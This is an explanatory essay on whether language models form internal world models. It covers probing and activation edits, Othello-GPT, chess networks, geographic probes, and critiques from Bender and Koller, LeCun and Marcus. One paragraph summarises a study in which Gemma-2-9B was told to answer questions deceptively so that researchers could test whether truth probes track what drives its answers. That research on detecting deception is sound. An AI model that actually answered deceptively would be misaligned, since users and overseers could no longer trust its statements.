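# When a language model's internal world model can track the world: missing variables, changing conditions and targets that must be acted on

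## What it means for a language model to track the world

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers adjust the network until it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. They do not explicitly train it to represent the people, places or objects that the text describes. Researchers have nonetheless been able to read the position on a game board, the contents of a beaker or the location of a city from numbers inside some trained networks.

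Many of them call such a representation a "world model". The Quanta Magazine article *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carrying a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Such an organism represents the current state of the world and also works out what would happen if it did something. A network might manage the first and fail at the second.

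A language model tracks part of the world when its internal representation keeps matching a state variable as it changes. A state variable describes the condition of some part of the world at a given time, such as whether a bridge is open. If the model's input never states the variable's value, the variable is hidden, and the model has to infer the value, if it can be inferred at all.

### Activations, probes and edits

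Most current language models are transformers. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas (2024) describes how they work in a recorded lecture, *Language Models as World Models*. The network assigns each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Successive layers revise each vector using the others, and the network uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its internal activations. The network computes these anew for each text, while its weights stay fixed after training.

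Andreas also gives a reason to expect activations to carry information about the world. Consider a text that describes several beakers of coloured liquid and then lists instructions for pouring and mixing them. People who write such instructions do not ask anyone to empty an empty beaker, so a predictor that tracks how much liquid each beaker holds will predict the next instruction better. It needs an "information state", which records what the text has established so far and leaves the rest open.

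To look for such a record, researchers use a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. They freeze the language model, run it on texts whose true state they know, fit the probe on some of those texts and test it on the rest. The usual probe is linear. It predicts the variable as g(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations, W and b are numbers the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction. Andreas and his collaborators used such probes on fairly small models and recovered the complete state of about 75% of the beakers, and of 95 to 97% of the objects in a text adventure game. A rule that assumes no beaker ever changes already scores 63% on the beaker task. Andreas adds that later researchers found this task too easy, because a record of which beakers had been emptied, with no count of the liquid, scores nearly as high as the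 probe.

Besides reading a model's activations, an experimenter can edit them while the model is running and observe whether its output changes. Andreas's group took one text that leaves the first beaker empty and another that leaves the second one empty, and combined the representations of the two empty beakers. No input text had produced this combination. The model's continuations were then consistent with both beakers being empty much more often than with either of the original states.

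### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can recover a variable from a language model's activations even if the model doesn't use that variable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, describes several ways that probe results can mislead. The probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the variable, as word frequency is with part of speech. A flexible probe may fit noise. Or the activations may contain the variable, left over from earlier processing, but no later layer uses it.

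Good controls catch some of these errors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a test by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in which the probe must also learn randomly assigned labels. Selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones, exposes a probe that has only memorised its examples. But a probe can also pass this test by finding a leftover variable, which the activations encode but the network does not use. Belinkov and two colleagues trained networks on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' activations.

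The direct check is to take the variable out. If w is the direction in which a linear probe reads it, the experimenter replaces the activations h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which removes the component along w and leaves everything at right angles to it. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this repeatedly for properties such as part of speech, and by Belinkov's account they found that a property which probes read well could disappear without much harm to the model's predictions.

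The information a probe can read from a model's activations can differ from the information the model uses to answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a 2025 study of image models that count objects, reports that probes easily decoded the count from certain final-layer activations that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping activations changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count there.

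In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the information a truth probe uses also affects a model's answers. They studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, which they told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke its activations into components, called features, and removed them in groups. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. This is a small preprint on one model and one task. The gap also narrowed when the researchers chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, where features that mattered to both flipped 12% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

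Evidence from edits can also mislead. As Barez and colleagues point out, a network may store the same information twice, so an unchanged output does not prove that it ignores the edited variable; an edit may also disturb other information, so a changed output does not prove that the network uses that variable. The evidence is most convincing when the experimenter changes the represented state and the output changes to match the new state.

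### Two senses of "world model"

Melanie Mitchell observes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that the term "world model" has no agreed definition. She quotes three from the literature, two of which require the representation to capture causes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) offer a more modest definition that an experimenter can test in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*

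They start from a world W and an observation function α, which turns the state of the world into the data that the network receives. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into activations, and the second part, f₂, turns the activations into an output. Let φ be a function that reduces the full world to some simpler description, such as the pieces on a board. The activations contain a world model if there is a readout g for which

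g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

for every state w of the world. In words: reading the activations gives the same answer as inspecting the world. Both g and φ must be simple, because a sufficiently complicated readout could extract almost anything. In practice the equation holds only approximately, and a network that roughly satisfies it may still rely on rules of thumb for part of its work.

Li and colleagues then add conditions that separate interesting cases from trivial ones:

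- A world model is *learned* if no equally simple readout gets the variable straight from the input. Counts of which words appear together already contain rough geographical information, so a map in the activations may owe little to the network.
- It is *emergent* if no simple readout gets the variable from the output. A network whose task is to report sentiment has to represent sentiment, and finding it there is no discovery.
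- It is *causal* if its value predicts some aspect of the output that varies. In a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews, Alec Radford and colleagues found one neuron that followed the reviewer's sentiment. When they fixed it at zero the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, positive text.
- It is *causally complete* if it determines the whole output. Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find such a model inside ChatGPT.
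- It is *local* if it works only for some states of the world. They suspect that this is the most one can hope for in a general-purpose system.

The condition of being learned is harder to meet than it looks. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens about systems that evolve by a fixed smooth rule in n dimensions. Under mild conditions, an observer who records one number at each step can reconstruct the shape of the whole system's motion from windows of 2n + 1 successive readings. A network that appears to have worked out the unseen dimensions may therefore be using information already present in its input. Locality matters just as much in practice, because evidence that a model tracks beakers in stories about beakers does not show that it tracks anything in a haulage firm's messages.

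This definition does not depend on a system's behaviour. If a program predicted every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, Li and colleagues would still deny that it has a model of the game. Their reason is that the usual dispute is about how a system works, and often about whether it will also succeed on inputs unlike those it was tested on.

They also say that they define a representation of the current state and leave the effects of actions to future work. Those effects are central to the other sense of "world model", which comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives the standard form, a transition model p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), which is the probability of each possible next state given the present state and the action taken. A separate observation model, p(oₜ | sₜ), describes what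 the agent perceives in each state. An agent with a transition model can plan by simulating different series of actions and comparing where they lead.

A language model can easily satisfy this formula without representing anything outside the text. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that every language model fits it if the "state" is the text so far, the "action" is the next token and the "transition" adds that token to the end. The construction is correct, but its state is only a string of words, so a claim that a language model has a transition model of traffic or weather needs evidence about traffic or weather.

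World models range from representations of a state to simulations of a system, with degrees in between. Andreas illustrates this range with models of the solar system. A map shows the planets' sizes and order. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, also shows where the planets will be next month, but its gears fix them in their present orbits. Only a physical simulation can show what would happen if Jupiter and Mars changed places. Asking whether a language model "has a world model" therefore means asking which questions can be answered from its representation, and how much work someone outside the model must do to get the answers.

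### The bridge, and five relations between text and state

An invented example helps distinguish the cases. A haulage firm's lorries cross a river by a bridge that is closed one day in ten. A language model reads the firm's messages about loads, departures, arrivals and delays. It receives no camera footage of the bridge and no notices from its operator, and in the basic version of the example, no message mentions whether the bridge is open. The firm wants to use the model to plan its routes.

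How well any model could do here depends on how the text relates to the state of the bridge. The table lists five possibilities.

| Relation between sequence and state | General example | The bridge |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence fully determines the state | A board after a complete list of moves | Drivers report every closure and every reopening |
| The sequence gives only evidence about the state | An opponent's cards, after some bidding | Several lorries arrive late, for no stated reason |
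| The sequence carries no information about the state | A coin tossed in another room | Today's messages concern only invoices |
| The state changes after the last observation | A parked car that its owner has since moved | The last report came at noon, and the lorry leaves at five |
| The state responds to what the model does | A price that moves when a trader buys | The traffic that the model sends over the bridge affects when it closes |

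These relations call for different standards of success. In the experiments on Othello-GPT, a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, the moves fully determine the board, so every error is the network's fault. When the text gives only evidence about the state, even a perfect reasoner will sometimes be wrong, and the best possible result is the correct belief state, which is the probability of each possible hidden state given everything observed. When the text carries no information about the state, as with today's bridge, a confident guess shows a defect in the model, but a wrong guess alone does not.

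For the last two rows, a snapshot of the world is not enough. To follow a changing state, a model needs some knowledge of how it changes and, eventually, a new observation. If the state responds to the model's own output, the model also needs to know the effects of an intervention, an action that sets a variable in the world from outside. The same situation can fall under different rows at different times. A driver's report may establish the state of a bridge at noon but leave it uncertain by evening, and once the firm starts routing lorries on the model's advice, that advice may itself affect the bridge.

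"The text" here could mean either the prompt or the training data that shaped the model's weights. A fact missing from the prompt may be present in the training data. Andreas found that probes could read facts about Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, from a model's representation of his name alone. The two sources can also conflict. When the prompt stated that Pichai worked for Apple, one fairly small model still called him the CEO of Google in its continuation. Editing the model's representation of his name could make it write about him as an Apple executive instead.

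In the haulage firm's case, training could teach the model facts that no message mentions, such as which towns the bridge joins, how long the detour takes, and even that the bridge closes about one day in ten. These are general regularities that hold from one week to the next. This morning's closure is a local condition. It happened after training ended, so the training data can't include it, and the messages might not mention it either. A larger training set of the same kind would improve the model's estimate of how often the bridge closes, but it still wouldn't show whether the bridge is open today. The model would have to infer that from clues in the messages, if there are any, or get it from a new observation.

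## The view that predicting text builds a world model

What the haulage firm's model can work out about the bridge depends partly on what it learned in training. The most optimistic view of language models starts from the training objective. For every token in the training text, a network incurs a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to that token. An ideal code would use the same number of bits to store the token, so a better predictor is also a better compressor of text. A network can lower its penalty by representing any fact that changes the probability of the next token. Because no network can memorise every text it will meet, people who hold this view expect a good enough predictor to learn to represent the process behind the text, such as the game behind a list of moves. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has speculated that language models develop abstract models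 of the world from language alone (Mitchell, *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*).

The bridge gives an idea of how large the incentive can be. Suppose that drivers report every closure and every reopening, and that a lorry arrives late 90% of the time when the bridge is closed and 5% of the time when it is open. A predictor that ignores the reports can only give "late" its overall frequency, 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.135. Let

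H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

which is the average penalty for predicting a yes-or-no outcome with its true probability q. This predictor pays H(0.135), or 0.57 bits, for each arrival. A predictor that remembers the latest report pays 0.9 H(0.05) + 0.1 H(0.9), or 0.30 bits. Keeping track of the bridge removes nearly half of the penalty, although nobody ever asks the model about the bridge.

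However, a low penalty does not show how a network achieves it. Sceptics suspect that language models pick up "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that does not reflect the process behind the sequence. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose a board game as a case in which they could distinguish surface statistics from a model of the process. Their group included the three people who wrote the 2025 definition of a world model.

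### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of the squares played therefore shows which squares are occupied, but a reader has to work through all the captures to know the colour of each disc.

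Li and colleagues generated 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. They wrote each game as a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5, using 60 tokens, one for every square except the four that are full at the start. They then trained an eight-layer transformer, starting from random weights, to predict the next move. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. The input did not indicate that there were two players, or that C4 is next to B4.

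The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time on games held out from training, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still 0.02%. The test games could reach board positions that also occurred in the training games, but their sequences of moves were not in the training data.

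The researchers then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, only a little better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer, which can learn nonlinear relations, had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

To edit the activations, they took an unfinished game, picked one square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc there. They repeated the adjustment over five layers, because later layers otherwise brought back information about the original board. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves and counted the false inclusions and omissions. Over 1,000 positions that can occur in play, the network averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the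 edits. Over 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, against 2.59 without the edits. These impossible positions are the most persuasive part of the experiment, because no game in the training data could have included them.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a compelling case of an internal model of something external. It compares Othello-GPT to an onlooker who can't see the board you are playing on but keeps calling out moves, nearly all of them legal. If you then found a grid made of two sorts of seeds that showed the exact state of your game, you would conclude that the onlooker was keeping track of the board and using it to choose which moves to call.

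### A board of "mine" and "yours"

Mitchell did not find the 2022 probes convincing, because a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to do some of the computation itself. If the activations held only a compressed record of the moves, such a probe might work out the board from that record, and its accuracy would not show that the model represents the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the same doubt. Even random weights preserve some information about the moves, so the poor score on the untrained network counts against the idea that the probe works out the board itself, but does not rule it out.

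Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of the doubt by changing the labels. They trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes that used the labels "black", "white" and "empty". The network plays both sides, so the same black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. No single direction in the activations represents "black", so a linear probe for black discs must do badly.

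Nanda and colleagues also made edits simpler, by adding a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations instead of adjusting them step by step. This left an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they erased a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. Mitchell writes that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result, and that it made her rethink her position.

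Editing one square of a network's internal board can still change another. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a similar network and changed the disc on A1 in its internal board, which should not have affected the legal moves. The disc on B2 changed too, and a legal move lost most of its probability. Baldwin could not tell whether the network had mixed the two squares together or the probe had picked up a correlation between them.

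More recent work has largely confirmed the Othello result. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all of them made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Prior training on ordinary language did not reliably help and often made results worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, between 2.8% and 6.2% of attempts failed. Yuan and Søgaard could also map one model's internal features onto another's with up to 99% similarity, which they consider stronger evidence than the probes. This shows that different networks arrive at similar representations, but a match between two networks is less direct evidence of a world model than a match with the board.

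### Chess, and the skill of the players

Othello-GPT learned from random games, and attempts to repeat the edits on a network trained on human games had gone poorly. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset was too small. He trained two networks only to predict the next character in 16 million chess games from the website Lichess, written in ordinary notation. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe classified each square as empty or as one of 12 kinds of piece with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network.

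Karvonen then found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the piece's direction from the activations, without changing the written game. Before this edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, and most of the illegal moves were attempts to move it. After the edit, 92% were legal. The remaining illegal moves suggest that the edit was imperfect, and it did make the network's representation of some other pieces less distinct.

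Human games, unlike random ones, also have players of different strengths. A network can better predict a strong player's next move if it represents that the player is strong, so by the compression argument skill is worth representing. The input never included player ratings, but a linear probe on the trained network distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on the untrained network.

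Karvonen also changed how well the network played by adding or subtracting a direction for skill. Against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, starting from positions reached by 20 random moves, the network won 16.7% of games without the edit and 43.2% with the skill direction added. From the normal starting position, adding the direction raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%. The network may predict weak play after 20 random moves, and adding the direction may correct its estimate of the players' skill.

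### Places, dates and characters in ordinary text

The best-known evidence from a general language model, rather than one trained on games, comes from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who in 2024 gave Meta's Llama-2 the names of places and historical figures. Linear probes of the model's activations recovered the coordinates of places worldwide with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91, where R² is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probes' predictions account for. The probes also recovered dates. Gurnee and Tegmark called such representations "the basic ingredients of a world model".

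This evidence began to look weaker when *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated part of the analysis with static word vectors. These give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it, without running the name through a network. They still predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. The language models did better, but mostly because they put places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, every method ordered the places or people poorly. Barenholtz then gave each Wikipedia entry its own static vector, so that places with the same name no longer shared one. These vectors matched one small language model, Pythia-2.8B, on coordinates and the smallest Llama-2 on year of death.

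*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains where such maps might come from. If place names appear together more often the closer the places are, training will arrange their vectors like a map. The paper proves this for word vectors and finds the same patterns in larger language models. Supporters of the compression argument can accept this explanation, since the text's statistics reflect the real layout of places and a network that compresses them will reproduce that layout. But they can't also cite the map as evidence that the network computed something beyond word associations.

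The same problem affects some evidence about characters in stories. Researchers had reported that activations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict which emotion a character feels, even in stories whose author was told not to name it. On similar stories covering 12 emotions, Barenholtz found that averaged static vectors ranked a story with a given emotion above one without it 84 to 88% of the time. He did not test the separate finding that these activations affect the model's behaviour.

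Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this kind of comparison into a measure. The floor is the score that simple features of the input already allow, the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the share recovered is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In one test, a small transformer had to combine the results of several studies without seeing how much their true effects differed. When the data changed, the score of a probe for the studies' total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered stayed about the same, at 78% before and 82% after. Garg also revisited four well-known studies of language models, including those on geography and the Othello board. Some of their claims held up against a floor computed from the text alone, while the text largely explained others.

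*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how models represent the positions of objects described in a text. It compares linear probes with nonlinear ones for the same reason that the comparison mattered in Othello. The edits to the beaker stories are still better evidence than a high probe score. The entity-tracking experiments test whether models can follow objects through long series of changes.

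### Language models as a special case

Some researchers go further and argue that a language model is itself a world model. Paul Dubois argues this formally in *From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper that treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. He is responding to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that general intelligence requires systems that predict in an abstract internal space instead of predicting tokens. Dubois replies that tokens are only the interface, as in Othello-GPT, where the model's activations represent the board.

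He attaches five conditions, each of which restricts a language model compared with world models in general:

- Its state can only be a sequence of discrete tokens.
- Each of its actions adds one token, whereas an agent's action might be to open a valve or turn a wheel.
- It stores no separate state, and recomputes what it needs from the text on every pass.
- It learns from plain text, with no records that pair a state and an action with the state that followed.
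- Its architecture, the transformer, suits discrete tokens.

Dubois thinks developers can relax these conditions gradually. A network might predict several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, then its own next internal state, all still using ordinary text. Predicting how an external action changes the world is harder because it requires samples that record observations before and after an action. Dubois estimates that developers have only about 10⁹ such samples, compared with about 10¹³ tokens of text. He concedes that current language models cannot plan with such predictions while taking in new observations.

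*LLMs are world models*, an essay by a physicist, argues less formally for a similar conclusion. It claims that language models model the world of written thought, which is as legitimate a subject as the motion of physical objects. It also acknowledges that a robot can poke its surroundings and watch what happens, while the text that trains a language model is much more static.

Neither argument adds evidence about what is inside a network. Dubois's construction would hold equally for a language model that predicted badly, so the empirical evidence comes from Othello-GPT, the chess networks and Llama-2.

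### One board or many rules of thumb?

In mid-2024, students in a training programme created by Neel Nanda published a blog post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, that changed how people interpreted the Othello result. According to Mitchell, they agreed that the activations contain the board but conjectured that the network computes it with many local rules. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". Individual rules are sometimes wrong and can contradict each other, but together they nearly always produce the right board.

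Mitchell thinks this makes the network more like Ptolemy's epicycles than an orrery. It predicts well, but its knowledge is specific to one version of the game and would be hard to adapt to a 10 × 10 board. She concludes that there is still no strong evidence that language models have abstract world models.

Defenders can reply that the objection concerns how the network computes the board, while the edits show that the network represents the board and that this representation affects its moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which searches for such neurons, still describes the network as updating its board and then using it to choose legal moves. The 2025 definition of a world model requires a simple readout of the state, but allows the network to compute that state by a complicated method.

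The architecture also makes a compact method difficult. A person following a game updates the board after each move and starts the next update from the result. A transformer can use the board it computed for one move to update the next only at a later layer, so each update uses a layer. Nanda and colleagues point out that following a whole game this way would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. One commenter on the students' post thought that many rules working in parallel might be "somewhat close to optimal within the constraints of its architecture".

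This reply defends the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it, but gives less support to the hope that compression leads to general rules. Nanda and colleagues had found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, and does so more often towards the end. As the board fills up, each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so shortcuts may be enough. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, leaving 0.11 errors against 1.99, which led them to suggest that several mechanisms operate side by side. Researchers have since used taxi routes to test the separate question of how such a mixture performs when the rules or the layout change.

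### What the list of moves settles

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, took the Othello work as evidence that "LLMs build world models". *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts the smaller claim that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. It argues that using this representation does not establish that the network can build another one.

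The choice of game also limits the evidence. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello as a deterministic process in which a fixed rule turns a sequence of moves into a board. Li and colleagues chose the board as a target partly because a short program can compute it from the moves. Chess notation also fully determines the position. In both games, a token accounts for every change to the board, so two games with the same moves always end in the same position.

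Player skill in chess is different because it is hidden. The same opening moves might come from a beginner or a master. The skill edits suggest that the network uses its estimate of skill, but a player's rating stays the same throughout a game, and the probe was tested after dozens of moves had provided evidence of it. Baldwin tried a related case in Othello, generating games in which each player favoured one corner of the board 80% of the time. A probe identified the preferred corner with 99% accuracy. It also reached 93% on a network that had not been trained on these players' games, because discs pile up near the favoured corner and the board alone nearly reveals the preference. When Baldwin edited the preference, the network's first choice of move changed, but the edit never fully removed the old one. Games with hidden cards, such as poker, are a harder test.

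If drivers report every closure and reopening of the bridge, the firm's model can work out the bridge's state from the messages, much as Othello-GPT can work out the board from the moves. Keeping track of those reports can save it 0.27 bits on each arrival message. Without them, it can save only as much as the remaining messages reveal about the bridge. If the firm's messages are only about invoices, no token depends on whether the bridge is open, so training the model to predict them does not encourage it to represent the bridge's state.

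## The view that text omits variables and actions a model needs

Critics of language models think that text leaves out much of the world, like a bridge that no message mentions. They make two independent arguments, which often appear together.

This view combines two claims. The first is that people write down only a small part of what happens, so most of the world's state never reaches the model. The second is that a model that only reads cannot learn what actions do, because it never takes an action and sees the result. For example, a camera on a bridge would give a haulage firm's model some of the missing information, but the model would still not have sent a lorry and seen the result.

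### The octopus on the cable

The best-known case for the first argument is a thought experiment in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They distinguish form, the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which links an expression to something outside language. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to communicate. A system trained only to predict strings receives the expressions without the i paired with each one. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how e and i are related, however much text it receives.

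In their story, two castaways, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus called O taps the cable. He is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, but he knows no English at first and cannot see either island. After listening for a long time, he can predict B's replies accurately. He then cuts the cable and answers A himself, pretending to be B.

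O does well while A makes small talk, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer similar messages with praise, so O praises the catapult, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. No earlier reply fits, and O cannot work out a new one without knowing what sticks and bears are.

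Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" A current model would give sensible advice. That weakens the story as a forecast but doesn't refute the principle, because developers no longer train models on plain text alone.

A second thought experiment from Bender and Koller is harder to dispute. Someone trains a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without inputs or outputs for any program, and then asks it to run one. Bender and Koller agree that the test is unfair, and say this is their point, because the training data lacks what the model would need to pass it.

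The octopus story combines two kinds of ignorance. O has never handled a stick, and he can't see what is happening on A's island. B can't see the island either, so if B could help, it would be because B knows about sticks and can combine that knowledge with what A writes. The story therefore bears on background knowledge, and does not show that a reader of messages can't follow a situation they describe. Othello-GPT followed a board from the moves alone. In the same way, O might keep an accurate count of A's coconuts without being able to recognise one. The haulage firm needs this kind of tracking, because its model has to work out whether the bridge is open but doesn't have to recognise a bridge.

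### What people bother to write

Text can mislead even when it covers the right subject. Bender and Koller point out that how often people mention something may not match how common it is. Their example is that nearly all dogs have four legs, but people seldom say so.

The bridge example can show how large the mismatch may be. Suppose, in a variation on the basic version, that drivers mention the bridge on 60% of the days when it is closed and on 2% of the days when it is open. They always tell the truth, and there is never more than one mention a day. Since the bridge is closed on 10% of days, the share of mentions that come from closed days is

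(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.77.

A model that predicts these messages perfectly will therefore give "closed" a probability of 77% whenever a message begins "The bridge is". That figure is correct for the messages, but if the firm uses it as a forecast for an ordinary day, the firm will overestimate the chance of a closure nearly eightfold. To correct for this, the model would have to represent how often drivers say nothing, which it could learn only if something else in the messages, such as arrival times, depended on whether the bridge was open.

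Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, treat text as an observation of the world's state and point out that different states can produce the same text. More text of the same kind may therefore not distinguish those states, although other assumptions or data might. They accept that probes have found entities' states and spatial relations inside language models, but object that the training objective does not force this structure to be consistent or to update correctly.

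### LeCun on noisy, continuous data

Yann LeCun's version of the first argument is about the kind of data as well as the amount. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) compared the text used to train a large language model with what a four-year-old has seen. The text comes to about 3 × 10¹³ tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, and would take a person 400,000 years to read. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte a second, have delivered 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

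The two totals are nearly equal, so the comparison shows only that vision supplies a lot of data quickly. It also counts raw bytes, most of which LeCun thinks a good model should discard. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he gave the example of a pen balanced on a hand. We can predict that the pen will fall when the hand lets go, but not in which direction, or what every pixel of the next video frame will look like. A language model represents uncertainty by assigning a probability to each token in a fixed vocabulary. There is no comparable list of possible video frames, and a network that must produce a single frame tends to blur the possibilities together.

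LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It turns an observation into an abstract representation and predicts the next representation, so it can drop details that are impossible to predict. With a camera on the bridge, such a system could ideally represent whether the barrier is down and leave out the ripples on the water.

LeCun also requires a world model to be a transition model, meaning one that predicts the results of an agent's actions. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous. He makes an exception for code and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning is mostly manipulating symbols.

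LeCun states this claim more strongly on some occasions than on others. Gamble quotes him saying that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions, while The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports the milder view that they do not do so reliably. The milder view is much easier to defend, because a language model can correctly describe the consequences of many everyday actions. LeCun also has a commercial interest in the question. He founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build JEPA-style models, and Gamble's firm is an investor.

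### Losing track of what the text does contain

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a different objection, which would apply even if text left nothing out. His 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of some set of things. An ant keeps one when it wanders about and then walks straight home. A conventional chess program keeps one by storing the board and updating it after every move. Marcus argues that nobody can point to the place in a language model that stores everything about a particular person, or to the procedure that updates it.

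Chess is his main example. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it tried to make that move in a game that a reader sent him. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher forced o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, into an illegal move after four moves in one game and six in another.

The programmer Yossi Kreinin (2025) describes a similar experience in *LLMs aren't world models*. He played weak moves because few games in a model's training data would contain them, and by the ninth move the model had lost track of the board. He also asked a model how the image editor Krita combines a partly transparent layer with the one below. It wrongly replied that the normal mode uses no mathematical formula. In a third conversation, a model asserted that a planned change to the Python programming language would let ordinary programs corrupt memory, and cited crash reports as evidence.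 Kreinin replied that people had filed those crashes as bugs, which suggests that Python's developers don't intend them.

These are anecdotes about particular models, and the chess examples are dated. In a September 2025 update quoted by a Hacker News commenter, a tester reported that GPT-5 could beat an average player on chess.com. Adam Karvonen's chess networks, which learned to track the board from the text of games, are stronger evidence against a general version of the complaint. Marcus allows that the Othello result may be an exception, but he asks for an explicit model that an engineer could point to and inspect. A network can satisfy the 2025 definition of Li and colleagues without having such a model.

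Kreinin's explanation of the failures matters more than the examples because it challenges the compression argument. He thinks knowing where the pieces are would only very slightly help a general language model predict its training text, so any world model it acquires is an accident that nobody can count on. In the bridge example, tracking drivers' reports saved 0.27 bits on each arrival message, which is a large gain for a model trained only on the firm's messages. But if a general model's training text contains one such message per million tokens, the average saving is 0.00000027 bits per token.

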